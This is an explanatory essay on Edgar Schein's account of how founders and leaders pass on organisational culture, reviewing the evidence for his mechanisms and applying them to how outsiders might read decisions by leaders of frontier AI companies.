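# Schein's account of how leaders transmit culture, applied to AI labs

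## What did Schein say about how leaders pass on a culture?

Organisational culture is the set of assumptions that members of an organisation share about how to do their work and treat one another. Edgar Schein (1928–2023), a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought these assumptions come mainly from leaders, especially founders. He argued that staff learn what a company really values by watching what its leaders ask about, get angry about and spend money on, and whom they promote or push out. Charters and value statements matter less, and in a young company they matter only when they agree with how the leaders behave. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish many such statements, but outsiders see little of their leaders' daily conduct. Schein's account offers a way to interpret the conduct they do see.

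Schein was born in Zurich, moved to the United States in 1938 and took a doctorate at Harvard in 1952. He then served in the US Army, where he became interested in how institutions shape people while interviewing American prisoners of war whom Chinese forces had tried to indoctrinate during the Korean War. Somers's *5 enduring management ideas from MIT Sloan's Edgar Schein* traces his concept of coercive persuasion to these interviews. This is the idea that people who cannot leave an institution sooner or later take on its beliefs, and Schein thought the same of employees whose pay or tenure ties them to a firm. He joined MIT in 1956 and worked for many years as a consultant. Most of what he knew about leaders came from sitting in their meetings while he helped with problems they had brought to him. He published his main book on culture in 1985, revised it alone in 1992, 2004 and 2010, and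 revised it again in 2016 with his son Peter.

### Culture as something a group has learned

Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, defined a group's culture as a pattern of shared basic assumptions that the group learned while solving two kinds of problem. The first, external adaptation, is surviving in the outside world, which involves settling on a mission, goals, the means to reach them, how to measure results, and what to do when results disappoint. The second, internal integration, is establishing what members need to work together, such as a common language, a sense of who belongs, and rules about who holds power and what earns reward or punishment. An assumption enters the culture only if it has worked well enough for the group to consider it valid and teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel about those problems.

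Because culture in Schein's sense is learned, a leader cannot decree it. In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, Schein (1983) explains that a founder who "embeds" a belief has only got people to try doing things a certain way, and they will keep doing it only if they see it solve their problems. Some organisations may have no overall culture in this sense, because members come and go too fast or have never been through anything together. Schein's definition also doesn't imply that a culture is good. He thinks that how well a culture serves an organisation depends on how it fits the organisation's surroundings, which change over time.

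In *Organizational Culture*, a 1990 article in *American Psychologist*, Schein separated three levels at which an observer can study a culture. Artifacts are whatever a visitor can see, hear or feel, such as the office layout, the dress code, how people address each other, the products, the company records and the printed statement of philosophy. Espoused values are what members say they value when asked why they do things as they do. Basic assumptions are beliefs so settled that members no longer argue about them and mostly do not notice them.

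One of his cases shows how the levels of a culture can differ. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was an American computer manufacturer that its founder, Ken Olsen, still ran about thirty years after he started it. (The 1990 article calls it the "Action Company"; Schein (2004), the third edition of *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, gives the real name.) A visitor to DEC saw open offices, no executive dining room, no reserved parking, and meetings in which people interrupted each other and fought. Staff explained this by saying that their fast-moving industry needed hard work, innovation and quick solutions, but that doesn't explain the fighting. Schein traced it to a few underlying assumptions: that good ideas come from individuals, that the only way to find out whether an idea is true is to let people attack it, and that each person must do what they think is right even against the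 boss's orders. He found that staff also assumed the company was a family that would look after them whatever they said to each other, which made the fighting bearable.

Schein missed this himself at first. He spent months advising DEC's managers to listen better and interrupt less. They thanked him, but their meetings didn't change. He became useful only when he accepted that they thought they were discovering truth, and started writing their half-finished ideas on a flip chart so that interrupted speakers could return to them.

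Assumptions usually begin as values that somebody proposes and others can dispute. When a value keeps working, people stop disputing it, and eventually it hardly occurs to anyone that they could. This is why cultures change slowly and why assumptions are hard to identify from outside. An outsider can easily collect artifacts and espoused values, but Schein thought that uncovering assumptions took both insiders willing to examine themselves and an outsider who kept asking about every mismatch between what people claimed and what they did.

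### The twelve mechanisms

The obvious explanation of how leaders get their beliefs across is charisma. Schein accepted that charisma works, and set it aside because few leaders have it and nobody can predict its effects. He was after the things that every leader does, gifted or not. In the 2010 edition he listed twelve and divided them in two. The six primary mechanisms are kinds of behaviour, and they teach a culture directly:

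1. What leaders pay attention to, measure and control on a regular basis. This covers formal targets but also casual remarks and questions, which can teach just as much if they keep returning to the same subject. Schein thought it the most powerful of the six.
2. How leaders react to critical incidents and crises. Anxiety makes people learn intensely, and a group tends to repeat whatever relieved the anxiety last time. A crisis, for this purpose, is whatever the leaders treat as one.
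3. How leaders allocate resources. Budgets reveal what leaders believe about acceptable risk, about what the organisation is good at, and about whether plans should come from the top or from below.
4. Deliberate role modelling, teaching and coaching. Leaders teach by welcome speeches and training videos, but Schein thought their informal conduct, when staff happen to see it, the stronger lesson.
5. How leaders allocate rewards and status. Staff compare who receives the promotions, raises and good appraisals with what the company claims to reward, and believe the former.
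6. How leaders recruit, select, promote and excommunicate. Leaders tend to hire people who resemble those already there, often without knowing that they do it. Excommunication is Schein's word for pushing a member out, whether by dismissal, by isolation or by a move to a job that everyone recognises as less important, even one with a grander title.

The six secondary mechanisms are more formal, and Schein gave each of them a weakness:

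- Organisational design and structure, meaning how leaders divide the work and who reports to whom. Employees can interpret the same chart in several ways.
- Systems and procedures, the recurring reports, reviews and forms. They can turn a leader's attention into routine, but a system that leaders never thought about may teach something they did not intend.
- Rites and rituals, such as award lunches or regular retreats, which show only a small part of the culture.
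- The design of physical space and buildings. If leaders leave this alone, an office reflects the assumptions of its architect.
- Stories about important events and people, which grow shorter and more ambiguous with retelling, and which leaders cannot fully control.
- Formal statements of philosophy, creeds and charters. These contain the espoused values, and at best they cover the part of the culture that leaders find useful to publish.

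In the 1983 paper, Schein used a single list that ran from explicit teaching to messages the founder might be unaware of sending. He considered role modelling, what leaders pay attention to, and how they react to critical events the most potent items. By the 1990 article he had split the list into five primary and five secondary mechanisms. These did not include resource allocation or rites and rituals. Both appear in the 2010 edition, though he may have added them in the 1992 or 2004 edition. Readers who use the older list will therefore miss resource allocation, the mechanism that most naturally covers how an AI company divides its computing power. Even in 2010 Schein gave resource allocation little more than a page, nearly all of it about budgets and debt. In the last edition, Schein and Schein (2016) kept the chapter on embedding and also asked how hard leaders should press their beliefs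 on an organisation. Their short-run test is whether the organisation is succeeding, and their other test is whether the beliefs fit the larger cultures around it.

### Consistency, silence and mixed signals

Schein's applications depend less on the list of mechanisms than on a few rules about how they work. One is that consistency matters more than intensity. Leaders who ask about safety at the start of every meeting, as a chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa did, teach its importance better than leaders who give one passionate speech on it. At DEC, by contrast, a brilliant technical manager would launch an initiative and demand total support for it, then launch another two weeks later without saying whether people should drop the old one. Staff two and three levels down stopped trying to follow him and used their own judgement.

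Staff also learn from what leaders ignore. DEC's managers often ran over budget, missed schedules and shipped imperfect products, and Olsen rarely commented as long as the manager seemed to have the problem under control. Leaders also said little about overstaffing and loose cost control in the design departments. Staff concluded that making a good product mattered far more than keeping costs down, and Schein thought they were right. Olsen also left a less attractive habit uncorrected. DEC's official creed put customers first, but its engineers often assumed that they knew better than the customer.

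When leaders send mixed signals, by attending to too many things or to different things on different days, subordinates fall back on other cues and their own experience. Because experience differs between departments, the organisation ends up with several subcultures, each with its own assumptions. Schein gives the example of a chief executive who believes that line managers should run their own finances but builds up a strong central finance department and studies its figures. Line managers and finance staff will each develop a view of who is in charge. If they end up fighting, Schein wrote, the cause is the inconsistent design, not anyone's personality. Subordinates also learn to work around a leader. Olsen wanted to give his engineers power but also to keep fatherly control, and some of his engineering managers took to agreeing with him in the meeting and then telling Schein in the corridor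 that they would do something different.

It follows, as Schein put it, that "leaders do not have a choice about whether or not to communicate". They can choose only how carefully they manage what they communicate. Staff learn something even from a leader's silence on a subject, though they can get the message wrong. Schein noted that people with an inconsistent leader waste a great deal of energy working out what the behaviour means, and may project onto the leader motives that do not exist. So evidence of what staff learned from a decision does not show what the leader believed, or vice versa.

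### Olsen's outburst

Schein's fullest example of a single lesson comes from an executive committee meeting in DEC's early years. The newly hired chief financial officer came to report on the business and handed out his analysis of the three main product lines. He pointed to one line in particular, where sales were falling, inventories were too high and manufacturing costs were rising fast. The vice president in charge of that line had clearly never seen the figures, and everyone sensed a confrontation coming. When the report ended, they all looked at the vice president. He said he wished he had had a chance to look at the figures, but he hadn't, so he had no immediate answers.

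Olsen then lost his temper with the vice president. Several people in the room later told Schein that they had expected Olsen to turn on the finance chief for showing off with data that nobody else had seen. Olsen rejected protests that the vice president could not have known, telling him that if he were running his business properly, he would have known everything the finance chief knew and had answers ready.

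The people present could draw several lessons from this. Olsen had let the falling sales and bloated inventory pass, so trouble in itself was forgivable. He had rejected the excuse that someone had sprung the data on the vice president, so managers had to have their own numbers. He had not punished the finance chief for the ambush, so embarrassing a colleague with facts was a lesser offence than lacking them. Schein thought people learned more from this than from any amount of talk about delegation and accountability. In terms of his three levels, the shouting was an artifact, delegation was the espoused value, and the underlying assumption was Olsen's belief that a good manager is always in control of his own situation.

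Schein wrote that the consistency of a leader's attention matters and its intensity does not, yet two pages later he called a leader's emotional outburst an even more powerful signal than regular questioning. The two claims are compatible only if the outbursts follow a pattern, as Olsen's did. He kept reacting the same way to managers who showed ignorance of their own area. If they said that other departments had caused the problem, or that Olsen himself had agreed to the plan, he told them that they should have raised it at once and forced everyone to think again. When he discovered that each product line had padded its orders to the factory by a small percentage, leaving the company with a mass of unsold stock, he said that the managers had lied and that he would dismiss on the spot anyone who did it again. A single outburst from a man who normally tolerated ignorance would more likely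 have puzzled people.

Not everyone in the room may have drawn Schein's lesson. A vice president could reasonably have learned to watch the finance department, or to avoid being the one Olsen was looking at. Schein heard his version from several people who were there, and the way DEC's managers behaved afterwards fits it, but it is still one consultant's account of one company. He also relied heavily on that company. The 1983 paper describes an unnamed "founder C" who gets publicly angry at managers for the same failings. Leaders can also teach a harmful lesson effectively. Olsen's habit of backing any project his engineers could argue for built DEC, but Schein counted the resulting inability to choose between projects among the reasons it failed.

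### Young firms and mature ones

Schein held that in a young organisation, the secondary mechanisms reinforce a culture but do not create one. The founder is present and the structure changes every few months, so employees judge what a new organisation chart or charter means by what the founder does next. If the charter matches the founder's conduct, it helps put into words what people have already picked up informally. If it does not, staff either ignore it or come into conflict over it.

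This changes as the organisation grows. Procedures that once recorded a founder's preferences stay in use after the founder has stopped attending to them or has left. People who joined later never saw the founder's original behaviour; they know the review process, the reporting lines and the stories. The more successful the organisation has been, the more reason its members have to trust these arrangements, and they begin to judge candidates for leadership by them. A candidate who would change the culture is then less likely to reach the top, and one who does is constrained by the structures and routines that once merely supported the founder. In the 2004 edition, Schein wrote that leaders first impose their assumptions on a group, and that the resulting culture later defines which kinds of leadership the group will accept.

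In the 1983 paper, Schein predicted that a manager who brings new assumptions into a founder's company will usually either give up or be rejected as foreign. He thought change was more likely to come through "hybrids", insiders who share the founder's core beliefs but have learned different habits in some part of the business, as manufacturing managers had in one company he knew. The signs he gave of a mature firm were success over some time, growth into units with their own subcultures, and the passing of control from founders to appointed chief executives and boards whose members serve limited terms. He set no age at which a firm becomes mature.

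### The five AI companies

The frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a mixed group by those signs. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he founded with other former OpenAI staff and which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk runs xAI, the maker of Grok. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and grew out of a start-up bought by Google, a much older company. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where AI research is one activity among several. All five men helped to found the organisation they lead or the one from which it grew, so Schein's remarks on founders apply to them more directly than to the heads of most large companies. Their staff compete hardest for compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Leaders must divide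 it, along with people and money, between capabilities work, which aims to make models more able, and safety work, which aims to keep them from causing harm. The two sometimes overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

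## How strong is the evidence that Schein's mechanisms work?

Schein's list can help outsiders interpret what AI company leaders do only if leaders transmit culture in the ways he described. The evidence for that is weaker than the tone of his textbook suggests. He drew the list from companies he advised, and most later studies compare leaders' personalities with their firms' cultures without measuring the mechanisms that might connect them. Two randomised trials in mental health clinics come closer to testing the mechanisms, and give fairly good evidence that managers who learn to back a new practice consistently can convince their staff that it matters. In one of them, staff then used the practice more. But those managers supervised small clinical teams, a very different role from that of a large company's founder, and neither trial separated the effects of different mechanisms.

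### What a consultant can see

Schein called his way of working clinical research. A researcher has to persuade a company to let them in, and then sees what the company is willing to show. Managers bring in a consultant because they want help with a problem, which gives them a reason to reveal things they would normally conceal. Schein thought this access mattered most at the top of an organisation, where leaders make policy and design rewards, and where companies had traditionally kept researchers out. Most of the behaviour on his list happens at that level.

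The method is good at finding things that researchers would not think to ask about. In his 1990 article, Schein compared DEC with a firm he called the "Multi Company", a century-old European chemical manufacturer with formal manners and a strict hierarchy. When an outside consultant left memos in one department with instructions to pass them on, they almost never reached anyone else. By working through this with insiders, Schein came to think that managers there regarded a job as private territory, so that giving a colleague information he had not asked for intruded on him and implied that he did not know his own work. A questionnaire written in advance would probably have missed this. Schein's main complaint about questionnaires was that researchers who write them have to assume they already know which questions matter in that company.

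The same pair of cases shows why the method cannot test causes. DEC still had its founder and the Multi Company was a hundred years old, but they also differed in industry and nationality, and Schein attributed part of the contrast to nationality. Nobody can observe how DEC would have developed without Ken Olsen. Clients also decide what the consultant looks at, and the consultant is trying to change the company while studying it. Schein both collected and interpreted the evidence, and he saw only firms that had chosen to hire him.

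In 1990, Schein wrote that research on organizational culture was still "seeking hypotheses rather than testing specific theoretical formulations", and that clinical work had neither the descriptive breadth of a long ethnographic study nor the rigour of quantitative tests. He also thought that researchers only partly understood how a group comes to share a lesson. The article lists his five primary mechanisms without citing a study for any of them. He saw nothing wrong with this in a young field, and advised researchers to wait to measure culture until they better understood what they were measuring.

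The evidence had not improved much seven years later, when the National Research Council's *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997), a review for the US national academies, concluded that theoretical discussions of organisational culture far outnumbered empirical studies and that the studies' results did not build on one another. Its opening case closely fits Schein's account. In 1979 Dan Daniels took over manufacturing at a Lockheed aircraft plant that was behind schedule and over budget. He sent every employee a memo on his philosophy, but he assumed that they would judge him by what he did, so he walked around the plant talking to people. He fired a manager who would not stop treating staff punitively, replaced another who would not give accurate information, and gave the rest blue flight jackets. By 1981 the plant was on schedule and under budget. *Enhancing Organizational Performance*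 acknowledged that it was not certain how the plant's culture had affected its workers' performance. Daniels changed several things at once, and workers can also get faster just by building more aircraft.

### Comparing leaders with their companies

Another approach is to measure many leaders and many cultures and see whether they go together. Giberson's *Embedding Leader Traits* used this approach to test Schein's claims, along with a related theory that companies attract, hire and keep people who resemble their founders. Giberson gave personality and values questionnaires to the top executives of 32 companies in the American Midwest, 18 of whom had founded their companies, and to 467 employees. To measure culture, he asked people to divide 100 points among descriptions of four kinds of organisation, according to how closely each resembled their own. One was cohesive and supportive, one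 adventurous, one competitive and goal-driven, and one governed by rules.

Giberson correlated each leader's scores on 15 traits and values with the average scores of that leader's employees. The average correlation was 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), and it was positive in 29 of the 32 companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks that leaders fill a company with people like themselves, because part of the correlation probably arises from people describing themselves in similar ways. The average employee in the study scored 3.99 out of 5 for conscientiousness, for example, so the profiles of two strangers would usually match to some extent. Giberson does not report the natural check, which is to match each leader with the employees of a different company. When he tested each trait and value separately, leaders and their staff resembled each other on only one of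 five personality traits, agreeableness, and on four of ten values, two of them by a relaxed standard of significance.

The link to culture was weaker still. Giberson predicted in advance which leaders' values would go with each kind of culture, and the prediction held for one kind out of four, the competitive, goal-driven type. There, leaders' values accounted for about 25% of the differences between companies. He got higher figures when he let software choose the best predictors from all the traits. Together, leaders' agreeableness and interest in learning accounted for 38% of the differences in how cohesive a culture was. But a program that picks from 15 candidate predictors across 32 companies will find some good-looking combinations by luck, and Giberson called these analyses exploratory.

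The sample is a bigger problem. Giberson recruited companies among his former consulting clients, through personal referrals and from talks he gave to business leaders. Half of them had 27 employees or fewer. The leaders invited the employees to take part, and Giberson had asked them to approach people whose hiring they had influenced. That is reasonable for a study of hiring, but it makes resemblance more likely. He acknowledged that he could not establish the direction of influence, and recommended following companies through their first few years. Above all, he measured leaders and cultures but not what leaders pay attention to or how they behave in a crisis. A correlation could therefore arise without any of the teaching Schein describes, if agreeable people like working for agreeable bosses.

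Later studies of larger companies have the same gap. Yair Berson, Shaul Oreg and Taly Dvir found in 2008 that Israeli companies tended to have innovative cultures when their chief executives valued self-direction, bureaucratic cultures when they valued security, and supportive cultures when they valued benevolence. Charles O'Reilly and colleagues reported in 2014 that the personalities of chief executives at technology companies were related to how employees described the culture. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found in 2015 that the values large American companies advertise had no relationship with their performance, but that companies performed better when employees saw their top managers as trustworthy and ethical. Schein would have expected the finding about advertised values, since he thought little of charters as a way to transmit culture. But the study concerns financial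 performance, and it doesn't show where the perception of trustworthy managers came from, since successful firms may find it easier to keep their promises.

### Training managers and watching what changes

Testing whether leaders' behaviour has any effect requires changing it in some organisations and leaving it alone in others. A group of American health researchers led by Gregory Aarons and Mark Ehrhart has come nearest to this. Their programme, Leadership and Organizational Change for Implementation (LOCI), trains managers in health services to get staff to adopt a practice that research has shown to be effective. *Embedding Mechanisms*, a supplement to a LOCI protocol, contains Schein's 2010 list of twelve mechanisms. *Implementation leadership and implementation climate in context*, a case study from one of the trials, also names two theories of leadership behind the programme.

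LOCI lasts a year. The managers who directly supervise clinicians attend five days of training, take a short coaching call every week, and receive reports on how their own staff rate them. Meanwhile, their executives meet the trainers to bring policies and procedures into line. The executives' work addresses a problem Schein recalled from studies in the 1940s and 1950s, in which foremen came back from leadership courses with changed attitudes but reverted to the old ones once they were back in their usual workplace.

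The more informative of the two trials took place in 21 outpatient clinics for young people in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada. The researchers wanted therapists to use measurement-based care, in which patients (or their parents) fill in a short symptom questionnaire at each session and the therapist uses the results to guide treatment. Measurement-based care works, but only about 14% of American clinicians who treat young people use any form of it. *Randomized Trial of an Organizational Implementation Strategy to Improve Measurement-Based Care Fidelity*, by Williams, Marcus and colleagues, randomly assigned 11 clinics to LOCI and 10 to a comparison group. Therapists in both groups received the same training and technical help with the questionnaire software, so the groups differed mainly in the support their managers received.

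They then followed 234 young patients for six months. For each patient, they divided the number of feedback reports the therapist opened by the number of sessions the patient attended. This rate averaged 23.1% in the LOCI clinics and 3.4% in the others. Patients in the LOCI clinics also improved more, by 0.31 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.58. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

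This is the best single piece of evidence for Schein's general view that what managers do changes what staff do. The usage data came from the software's own records, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the managers, and the therapists did not know which group their clinic was in. But the effect was modest in absolute terms. Even after the coaching, therapists opened no report for about three sessions in four, and the records do not show whether they acted on the reports they did open.

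In a companion paper, *Improving measurement-based care implementation in youth mental health through organizational leadership*, Williams, Ehrhart and colleagues (2024) looked at how the effect came about. They surveyed 252 clinicians five times over 18 months about implementation leadership (how proactive, knowledgeable, supportive and persistent the supervisor was about this particular practice), transformational leadership (a general ability to inspire people) and implementation climate (the sense among staff that the clinic expects, supports and rewards the practice). LOCI raised implementation leadership and implementation climate a great deal, and the gains were still large or nearly so six months after the programme ended. It raised transformational leadership slightly at four months and not detectably after that.

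The second trial, *A stepped-wedge randomized trial* (Skar, Braathu and colleagues, 2022), took place in Norway with 47 managers and 790 therapists in 43 public clinics that were introducing screening and treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In its stepped-wedge design, all the clinics got the programme, but in three groups that started at different times. Chance decided the order, and each group served as a comparison until its turn came. Therapists' ratings of their managers and clinics had been falling steadily before LOCI began. They then rose, and the decline stopped. The gains, shown in the table in standard deviations, were much smaller than in the American trial.

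| Staff ratings of | Williams and colleagues, 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months | Skar and colleagues, when LOCI began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation leadership | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Transformational leadership | 0.31 | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Implementation climate | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.19, or 0.24 on a second scale |

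The two teams calculated their effect sizes differently, so the columns can be compared only roughly. The Norwegian results also varied between groups. Transformational leadership improved in the adult clinics but did not change in the children's clinics. On the main climate scale, therapists who had learned to treat PTSD reported an improvement, but those who had learned only to screen for it did not. Skar and colleagues did not measure whether therapists changed how they worked or whether patients got better. They suggested that training staff without preparing their managers may do harm, because ratings fell until LOCI began. The fall could equally be early enthusiasm wearing off, a possibility they also raised for some of the therapists.

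Much depends on both trials, and there are several reasons for caution. Williams and colleagues calculated that better implementation leadership accounted for 82% of LOCI's effect on climate, and that better climate accounted for 71% of its effect on the use of questionnaires, though the uncertainty range for the second figure runs from 2% to 100%. They randomised clinics to the programme, not to levels of leadership or climate, so these percentages hold only if nothing else that LOCI changed contributed to the effects. They argue that leadership improved first, by month 4, and climate by month 12. But climate had also improved by month 4, by nearly a full standard deviation, so the surveys cannot establish which changed first.

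LOCI's developers delivered the American programme with members of the research team. They also trained the Norwegian trainers and co-wrote the Norwegian study. This is common when a programme is new, but an independent team might get smaller effects. The wider research programme has kept to similar settings. *Testing the leadership and organizational change for implementation (LOCI) intervention* (Aarons, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2017), for instance, describes a planned trial among 60 addiction treatment programmes in California. Nobody has run a randomised trial on company founders, and it is hard to see how anybody could. In the American trial, about a dozen clinicians per clinic answered the surveys, and many probably dealt with their manager every week, whereas most employees of a large AI company learn about their chief executive's behaviour at second or third hand.

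Lastly, the trials measured climate, which people can report in a survey and which Schein regarded as only a surface manifestation of culture. A therapist may notice that her clinic now expects questionnaires and start using them without changing her beliefs about good therapy. The gains lasted six months after the coaching stopped, which hints at a more durable change, but by Schein's definition a new practice becomes part of the culture only when people stop thinking of it as optional.

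### One mechanism at a time

None of these studies changed one mechanism while leaving the others alone. LOCI works on managers' attention, their coaching, the clinic's procedures and its rewards at the same time, which makes sense for a programme meant to succeed but makes it hard to tell which part mattered. A few results do bear on particular mechanisms in Schein's list.

The strongest support is for attention, which Schein put first, and for coaching. On the implementation leadership scale, staff report whether their supervisor knows about the practice, helps them with it and keeps at it when difficulties come up. This is close to what Schein meant by leaders who keep returning to the same subject. The ability to inspire, which resembles the charisma he set aside, had little effect in the American trial, and the researchers suggested dropping that part of the training. This is a small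 piece of evidence for his rule that consistency matters more than intensity.

The evidence for rewards is weaker. Skar and colleagues also asked therapists whether their managers recognised and rewarded good work, and LOCI made no detectable difference (an effect of 0.10), though climate improved anyway. This doesn't show that rewards are unimportant, since the programme put more emphasis on inspiring staff than on rewarding them, and public clinics probably have little money to hand out. Giberson compared leaders' traits with their companies' pay schemes, use of teams, social events and layers of management. Only 9 of 165 correlations were statistically significant, about the number expected by chance, which gives little support to the idea that a company's structure and pay reflect its leader's personality. Giberson suggested that customers, unions, technology and industry habits settle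 most such matters. If he is right, outsiders should be slow to interpret a company's pay system as a message from its chief executive.

The main evidence on recruitment is the resemblance between leaders and staff in Giberson's study, which has the problems already described. On induction, Schein and the sociologist John Van Maanen proposed that a formal process in fixed steps, with an experienced colleague as a model, leads new staff to accept everything they are taught, while a looser process with no model leads them to innovate. Schein reported preliminary support for this in 1990.

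The remaining primary mechanisms have no quantitative support in any of these studies. None measured how leaders divide resources or tested what a dismissal teaches the colleagues who stay, although Schein thought it taught them a great deal. For crises, he relied on his own cases and on research into small training groups. In a typical episode, a member attacks the leader, the leader hits back, the others stay silent and the attacker apologises. If this happens a few times, the group has a rule that nobody challenges the leader. This process is plausible and people have observed it, but only in small groups where everyone saw the same thing. In a company with thousands of employees, most people hear about a crisis through rumours and official announcements, and may not hear the same story.

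### Divided cultures and circular explanations

Some critics think better studies would not help much, because they object to how Schein conceived of culture. In 1983 Linda Smircich distinguished between treating culture as something an organisation has and treating it as something an organisation is. On the first view, a leader can act on a culture as they might act on a budget, and a researcher can measure it and look for its causes and effects. On the second, leaders are inside the culture, and their ideas about what a leader is and what counts as a crisis already come from it, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the culture they caused. The National Research Council took a middle position, treating culture as a property whose effects researchers can assess while accepting that it influences nearly everything people in an organisation do. Schein's writing moves between the two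 views. He describes founders giving young companies their cultures, but his account of mature companies, where the culture determines who becomes a leader, comes close to the second view.

The management scholar Mats Alvesson argued that an organisation's culture shapes its managers at least as much as they shape it, and that research on culture and leadership too easily adopts managers' flattering view of their influence.

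Joanne Martin, an organisational researcher at Stanford, objected to defining culture as what a group shares. She argued that a researcher who starts from that definition will report whatever people agree on and discard the rest as not culture. She said researchers can look at any organisation for what everyone shares, for what separate groups share among themselves, and for ambiguity, where people agree on one issue for a while and then disagree again. She thought a good study should use all three approaches, and that most studies of leaders used only the first.

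Schein had answers to some of this. His theory already allowed for organisations with no overall culture and for subcultures that conflict with each other. He also argued that cultures which seem ambiguous often make sense once an observer finds the assumptions underneath. A group can hold conflicting values and behave inconsistently while agreeing completely on its assumptions. It can also agree on its values and fall out later because its members' assumptions differed, which he thought was common after mergers.

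These replies are reasonable, but they make it hard to say what evidence would show that a leader had failed to transmit anything. Schein's theory explains consistent behavior among staff by shared assumptions, and it can explain inconsistent behavior by subcultures or by a deeper agreement that nobody has uncovered yet.

This leads to the charge that the whole approach is circular. Schein inferred Olsen's belief about good managers from his outburst at the vice president, so using that belief to explain the outburst would teach us nothing new. Similarly, an observer of an AI company might see a leader cut a safety team's budget, conclude that the culture does not value safety, and then cite the culture as the reason for the cut.

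Schein insisted that researchers first establish that a group has enough stability and shared history to have formed a culture. He also said that nobody could presume a culture's content or strength from what was visible on the surface. Working with insiders gives researchers a further check on their interpretation, although insiders who have spent months with a persuasive consultant may start to describe themselves in the consultant's terms.

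A better reply is that an assumption inferred from one set of observations can be tested against others. In the 1990 article, Schein used DEC's assumptions to predict where growth would strain the company. Its way of reaching decisions by argument might become too slow, its engineers' independence might become destructive, and its sense of family might break down when people no longer knew one another. He hedged each prediction, and many computer companies got into trouble in the following years for other reasons. But he published the predictions before DEC failed, and none of them just repeats what he had seen in the meetings.

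The LOCI trials avoid the circularity in one measure but not in another. The climate scale includes questions on whether the clinic recognises and rewards people who use the new practice, and whether it hires people with experience of it. Those are two of Schein's primary mechanisms, so when managers used them and climate scores went up, staff were partly just reporting that the managers had used them. The records of which feedback reports therapists opened do not overlap with the managers' conduct in this way, and they still differed between the two groups of clinics.

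## Which decisions inside an AI lab can outsiders read as signals?

Outsiders can learn most from decisions that a lab's staff saw, that required the leader to give something up, and that fit a pattern. Few of the decisions reported in the press meet all three conditions, and the best-known ratings of AI companies mainly assess what the companies have written about themselves. Outsiders can still learn something from press reports and ratings if they ask what else could explain a decision and who is giving the account.

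Schein warned that artifacts are easy to see but hard to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptians used them as tombs and the Maya used them as temples too. Schein also thought that observers who interpret artifacts alone tend to project their own background onto them, so someone used to formal offices may mistake a relaxed one for an inefficient one. A lab's decision to cancel a safety project is such an artifact. Someone who already thinks AI companies are reckless will see the decision as reckless, while an admirer of the company will see it as sensible cost-cutting. Schein settled such questions with the help of insiders at the companies he advised, which outsiders can rarely do.

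The table lists kinds of lab decisions that could express each of Schein's mechanisms. The last column gives the innocent explanation to try to rule out first.

| Mechanism | Lab decisions that express it | Where outsiders learn of them | Most likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders attend to and measure | Targets for launches, revenue, users and test scores; the questions leaders keep asking | Leaked memos, accounts of staff meetings, interviews | Sales and capabilities are easier to count than safety |
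| Reactions to crises | Pausing work after an incident, launching anyway, blaming someone, publishing a report | Incident reports, the press, outside investigators | Lawyers or regulators would have demanded the same of anyone |
| Allocating resources | Shares of compute, money and staff for safety work | Company pledges, people who left, job adverts | Compute is short everywhere, and some safety research needs little |
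| Role modelling and teaching | Leaders' essays and posts; whether they attend safety reviews | Essays, podcasts, leaked remarks | The leader is addressing investors or governments |
| Rewards and status | Promotions, pay, who presents at a launch | Announcements, press reports on pay | Rival offers set the price of scarce skills |
| Recruiting, promoting and pushing out | Hiring safety researchers, dismissing or sidelining a critic | Announcements, tribunal claims, leavers' posts | Poor work or misconduct that the company cannot discuss |
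| Secondary mechanisms, as a group | Reorganisations, oversight boards, safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies | Company websites and filings | The law requires the document, or the company has outgrown its old structure |

Outsiders have the best evidence on the secondary mechanisms, which Schein thought mattered least in a company its founder still runs, and the worst evidence on what leaders pay attention to every day, which he thought mattered most.

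### Five questions to ask

1. Did staff see it? A budget decision known only to a few executives may reveal their priorities, but it cannot teach anyone else anything until word gets out. It also matters how staff heard. People who learn of a colleague's dismissal from a newspaper may draw a different lesson from people whose manager explained it to them.

2. Was it costly to the leader? Promises are cheap, especially conditional ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said that he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's rating of AI companies, all of these offers depended on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. Anthropic gave up more when it lost a Pentagon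 contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

3. Was it repeated? Schein's rule that consistency matters more than intensity applies here. A single decision may come from a bad week or a tight deadline. Reporters look for unusual events, so a question that a chief executive asks every Monday is much less likely to reach the public than one angry outburst.

4. Do other mechanisms agree? If a lab announces a new safety team, outsiders can check whether the team gets compute, whether its members win promotion and whether leaders listen when it objects. This is also the best protection against the circular reasoning discussed earlier.

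5. Would a leader with other values have done the same? Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader who puts safety first would delay a launch in 8 out of 10 cases where tests find a fault. A leader who puts revenue first would delay it in 6 out of 10, because faulty products are embarrassing. Seeing a delay then raises the odds that the leader puts safety first by only a third (8 divided by 6). If the revenue-minded leader would delay in only 1 case out of 10, the same delay multiplies the odds by eight.

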